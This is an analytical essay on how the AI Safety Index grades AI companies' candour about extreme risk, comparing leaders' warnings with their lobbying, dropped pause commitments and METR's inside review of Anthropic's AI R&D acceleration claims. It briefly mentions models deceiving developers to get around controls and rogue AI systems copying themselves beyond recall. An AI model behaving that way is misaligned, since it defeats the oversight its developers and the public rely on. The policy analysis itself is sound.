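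The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on its outside panel to guard against bias. It says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and for its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) it favored academics over people from industry to avoid such conflicts. However, financially independent reviewers may still share similar views. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the index's evidence on extreme risk includes which executives signed it. On the institute's page for the 2026 edition, he calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" and complains that their chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

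People who study a danger professionally tend to worry about it, so a panel without worried members would probably lack expertise. But the institute could add a qualified reviewer who doubts extreme risk, or publish individual grades without names. Either would help readers see how much the grades depend on the panel's shared views. The institute's staff also influence the grades, though this is easier to overlook. They select the quotations that the independent reviewers read, and they introduce many entries with their own verdict. For instance, they tell reviewers that Anthropic and its leaders have been among the most consistent communicators of extreme risk.

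Elon Musk was an early supporter of the institute (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but his company xAI received a failing overall grade in 2026, so it is hard to believe that the institute grades it leniently.

### Claims that nobody can check

The Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Like AI Lab Watch, it also has trouble telling whether a company has poor safety practices or just hasn't disclosed its practices. It does not grade some practices, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

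This matters less for the extreme-risk indicator than for most of the others. Without access to a company's computers, reviewers can still establish that its chief executive warned a legislature about bioweapons. But they cannot establish whether the executive believed the warning, or whether staff had shown the executive a test result that contradicted it. Journalists and whistleblowers sometimes supply such evidence, which the institute uses. Otherwise reviewers can only compare a company's statements with one another and with its conduct.

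## What the index found and how statements compare with conduct

In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received their best grades for information sharing and public messaging. No company scored lower in that domain than overall.

| Company | Domain grade, December 2025 | Domain grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | B- | C |
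| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D | D- |
| xAI | C | D | F |
| DeepSeek | C- | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not included | D- | F |

In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received an A-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B, and xAI received a C+. The first edition, from December 2024, called the domain "Transparency & Communication" and used different indicators, so its grades are a poor baseline for later ones.

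Even the two latest editions are hard to compare. The domain's ten indicators kept their names, but the panel changed, and so did the list of companies that answered the survey. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025. Since the survey is one of the indicators, these changes may explain part of xAI's fall and Meta's rise.

Other grade changes are harder to explain. Google DeepMind rose from a C to a B-, although the new evidence on extreme risk and lobbying consists of a few interviews and speeches and a trade association's opposition to a safety bill. DeepSeek fell by a full letter, although the Future of Life Institute's staff wrote that DeepSeek's researchers and policy teams were engaging "a little more" with existential risk. A change in a company's grade between editions is therefore weak evidence that the company became more or less open. Anthropic's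 lead is more solid because it has come first in all three editions since the summer of 2025.

### Leaders who warn and companies that stay quiet

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has strengthened his warnings. The institute's staff quote his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which says that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to wield it. They say the essay puts the probability of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25%. They also cite a podcast from the same year in which he was 90–95% confident that "a country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years.

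The forecast about geniuses at least has a deadline. The 25% figure, as the index reports it, has no deadline or definition of catastrophe. Elon Musk's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" has the same problem, so nobody will be able to tell later whether either number was a good estimate.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has softened his public statements about AI risk. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2025 he wrote that living through the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, would feel "impressive but manageable". At a summit in India in 2026, he said that data centers could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, and that people would probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it.

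OpenAI's documents have not softened in the same way. In November 2025 the company called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down. It has since proposed that governments prepare "containment playbooks" for rogue AI systems that copy themselves and cannot easily be recalled. Altman may sincerely have become less worried. If so, it would help to know what reassured him, since his company still describes the danger in much the same terms.

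OpenAI also does well on disclosures that have little to do with its chief executive's tone. The index lists nine OpenAI reports since February 2024 on how people had misused its models, compared with three from Anthropic and one from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two of the nine companies that publish a detailed specification of how their models should behave.

At Google DeepMind, the warnings come from the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, rather than from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Google. Hassabis has compared AI to nuclear energy and says it is unclear "how controllable" superintelligence will be. Pichai said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, and in 2026 he emphasized the risks of unequal access to AI and changes to people's jobs. The index gives Google DeepMind a single grade that draws on both men's statements.

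Musk warns publicly about extreme risks from AI, but the institute's staff found that xAI's corporate communications do not share information about them. He told jurors in 2026, during his lawsuit against Altman, that AI "could kill us all". He had reason to stress the danger in court, but he has said similar things since 2014. Because the indicator counts what leaders say, xAI can get credit for Musk's interviews that it would not get for its own publications.

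Meta's public statements about AI risk have changed as people have joined and left the company. Its former president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, once compared the debate about existential risk to a moral panic, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described deception by AI as a longer-term, theoretical risk. The index's staff see more emphasis on catastrophe since Meta reorganized its leadership in 2025, partly because Alexandr Wang now leads its superintelligence work. However, the clearest warning they quote from Wang, about rogue actors using superintelligence to engineer bioweapons, comes from a paper he co-wrote before joining Meta, and his quoted remarks since then are vaguer. The index's staff also removed a statement by Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic of existential risk, because he had left the company. Meta's statements in the index can therefore show more concern about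 risk even if no one at the company has changed their mind.

Among the Chinese companies, only Z.ai has a chief executive who engages publicly with extreme risk, and the company's own communications do not mention the subject. Alibaba Cloud and its leaders rarely discuss it. A DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, warned at a state-backed conference that AI would shake society "to its core" by freeing people from work, a serious concern but a different one from mass death. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence may be a poor measure of his own candor.

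### What the companies ask of lawmakers

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve harm that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This comes close to requiring companies to report a near miss. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits.

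Anthropic endorsed both SB 53 and SB 315. Most of the evidence on Google and Meta concerns their trade associations. One that represents Google opposed SB 53, and another, to which both companies belong, opposed SB 315. xAI took no public position on either bill, although Musk had supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill.

OpenAI's record is more confusing, partly because the index contradicts itself. Reviewers criticized the company for opposing SB 53, but the evidence they received lists its position as "No public stance". The same evidence describes a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal and global standards and avoid separate state requirements, which the reviewers may have treated as opposition. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, calling for a "common baseline" among states, and reviewers complained that it had backtracked on Illinois legislation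 within a month.

They also pointed to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman founded with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 to fight "burdensome regulation", including requirements to test models for safety before release. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million backing candidates from both parties who want a national framework for AI. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company does not directly fund any super PACs.

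Lehane's distinction matters because a founder can hold political views that the company does not share. But Altman himself asked the Senate in 2023 for federal licensing and outside audits, and two years later told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". He made both statements in public, so he openly reversed his position rather than telling lawmakers one thing and everyone else another. OpenAI's own papers describe potentially catastrophic risks, yet its co-founder has supported a campaign against mandatory safety testing, and that contradiction is harder to explain.

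Google DeepMind's case is different because Hassabis may mean his warnings and still have little control over Google's lobbying. The reviewers' observation that Google is "largely uncooperative on policy" is a fair criticism of the company but weak evidence that Hassabis is insincere. Google's lobbying is still probably a better predictor of what the company will do than his interviews are.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports guardrails on AI and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates. The donation matches what Amodei says in public, and that match is what a test of consistency should measure. It doesn't show that his motives are pure, because funding a push for stricter rules can also serve a company's interests.

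### Anthropic's promise to pause

The staff found that Anthropic's statements and conduct differed most clearly when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, while Amodei was describing catastrophe as more imminent. The company replaced the commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it would not commit to following alone. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

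Anthropic's two positions can be consistent. If rivals would carry on anyway, stopping alone might put them ahead without making anyone safer, and someone who sincerely feared catastrophe could reach that conclusion. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. In their proposals, neither company specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

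But Anthropic could have considered the argument about competitors when it first made its promise. A commitment to stop is most valuable when the danger is close, and Anthropic withdrew this one while its chief executive, Amodei, was saying that the danger was getting closer. The withdrawal is a good reason to trust the company's future commitments less, but a much weaker reason to think that Amodei is lying about the risk, because warning the public while abandoning a safeguard makes the company look worse.

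### An inspection with inside access

Late in 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, compared one of Anthropic's public claims with the company's internal data. It published the results on the same day in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

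The claim concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If each model helps to build the next, outsiders have less time to notice a danger before a more capable system arrives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered this risk. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production software, and that this had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

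The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using the private data, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

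The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 in one of its thresholds. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches that threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

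Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the company's own doubt about whether the guess was on the right side of two. It therefore understated how far the acceleration might have gone. The omission is less serious than a false statement, but a reader of the public report could not have detected it.

In METR's separate assessment in October, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. The team attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. Those estimates describe October, so they cannot by themselves show that the August report was wrong.

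Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company had just told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed.

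### What Anthropic held back

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

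Both reasons can be true, so the decision is hard to judge from outside. AI Lab Watch also wanted companies to withhold some research of this kind. But this defense is stronger for training data and research methods than for the wording of the August report, because telling the public that the speed-up might exceed two would have taught a rival very little.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He suggested that Congress demand the unredacted version. That would let someone other than METR check the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors, although lawmakers would need technical help to understand it.

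How to interpret a redaction also depends on the evaluator's terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but asked only for minor edits. However, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, while the November team also saw internal measurements and interviewed staff. An evaluator who sees more will usually have more to leave out, so counting redactions would penalize the company that gave the most access.

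### The legal limit on misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage it. The law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances.

This is closer to a test of honesty than anything in the AI Safety Index. An executive who sincerely doubts extreme risk, as Mistral's does, can lose marks with the index's reviewers but would have a defense under SB 53 if the opinion were also reasonable. The law would be harder to apply to an incomplete statement. Anthropic's best estimate of its speed-up was below two, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so the August wording would be hard to call materially false.

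A regulator would also need to learn that a public statement conflicted with what the company knew, and employees are the most likely to notice. The 2026 survey asked which concerns each company's whistleblowing policy explicitly covers. Anthropic and Meta selected every option. OpenAI selected all but the one covering misleading communications about AI capabilities and gaps between public claims and internal practices. Its policy does cover violations of the law, so an employee could still report a statement that appeared to break SB 53. A misleading but legal claim would be harder to report under it.

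### Whether the grades changed anything

Mistral disputed the index's method when it received its grade. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete the survey, sign the EU's code of practice and take part in international reporting. Meta answered the next survey, which made details of its private whistleblowing policy public, but it still had not signed the EU code or filed a report under the G7 process.

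The same edition noted that Anthropic had shared details of its whistleblowing policy and promised to publish it soon. By July 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. The index may have helped, since its survey includes a question about whether the policy is public. But companies were also preparing for new rules in the United States and Europe, and the institute links the deadlines for those rules to the fuller safety frameworks that several companies published in the same period.

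There is less evidence that the index has influenced lobbying. In December 2025, the institute asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce their lobbying against state safety laws. OpenAI later endorsed SB 315, but the available evidence doesn't connect this to its grade, and in July the institute was still asking both companies to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments. xAI stopped answering the survey, and a company that expects a bad grade may decide that cooperating isn't worth the effort.

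The connection between criticism and disclosure is clearer in METR's earlier work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it had not adequately supported its conclusion about catastrophic risk from AI that automates research. METR also published an updated review that took account of planned changes to the report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. Its criticism of a particular argument gave Anthropic something more specific to fix than a letter grade does.
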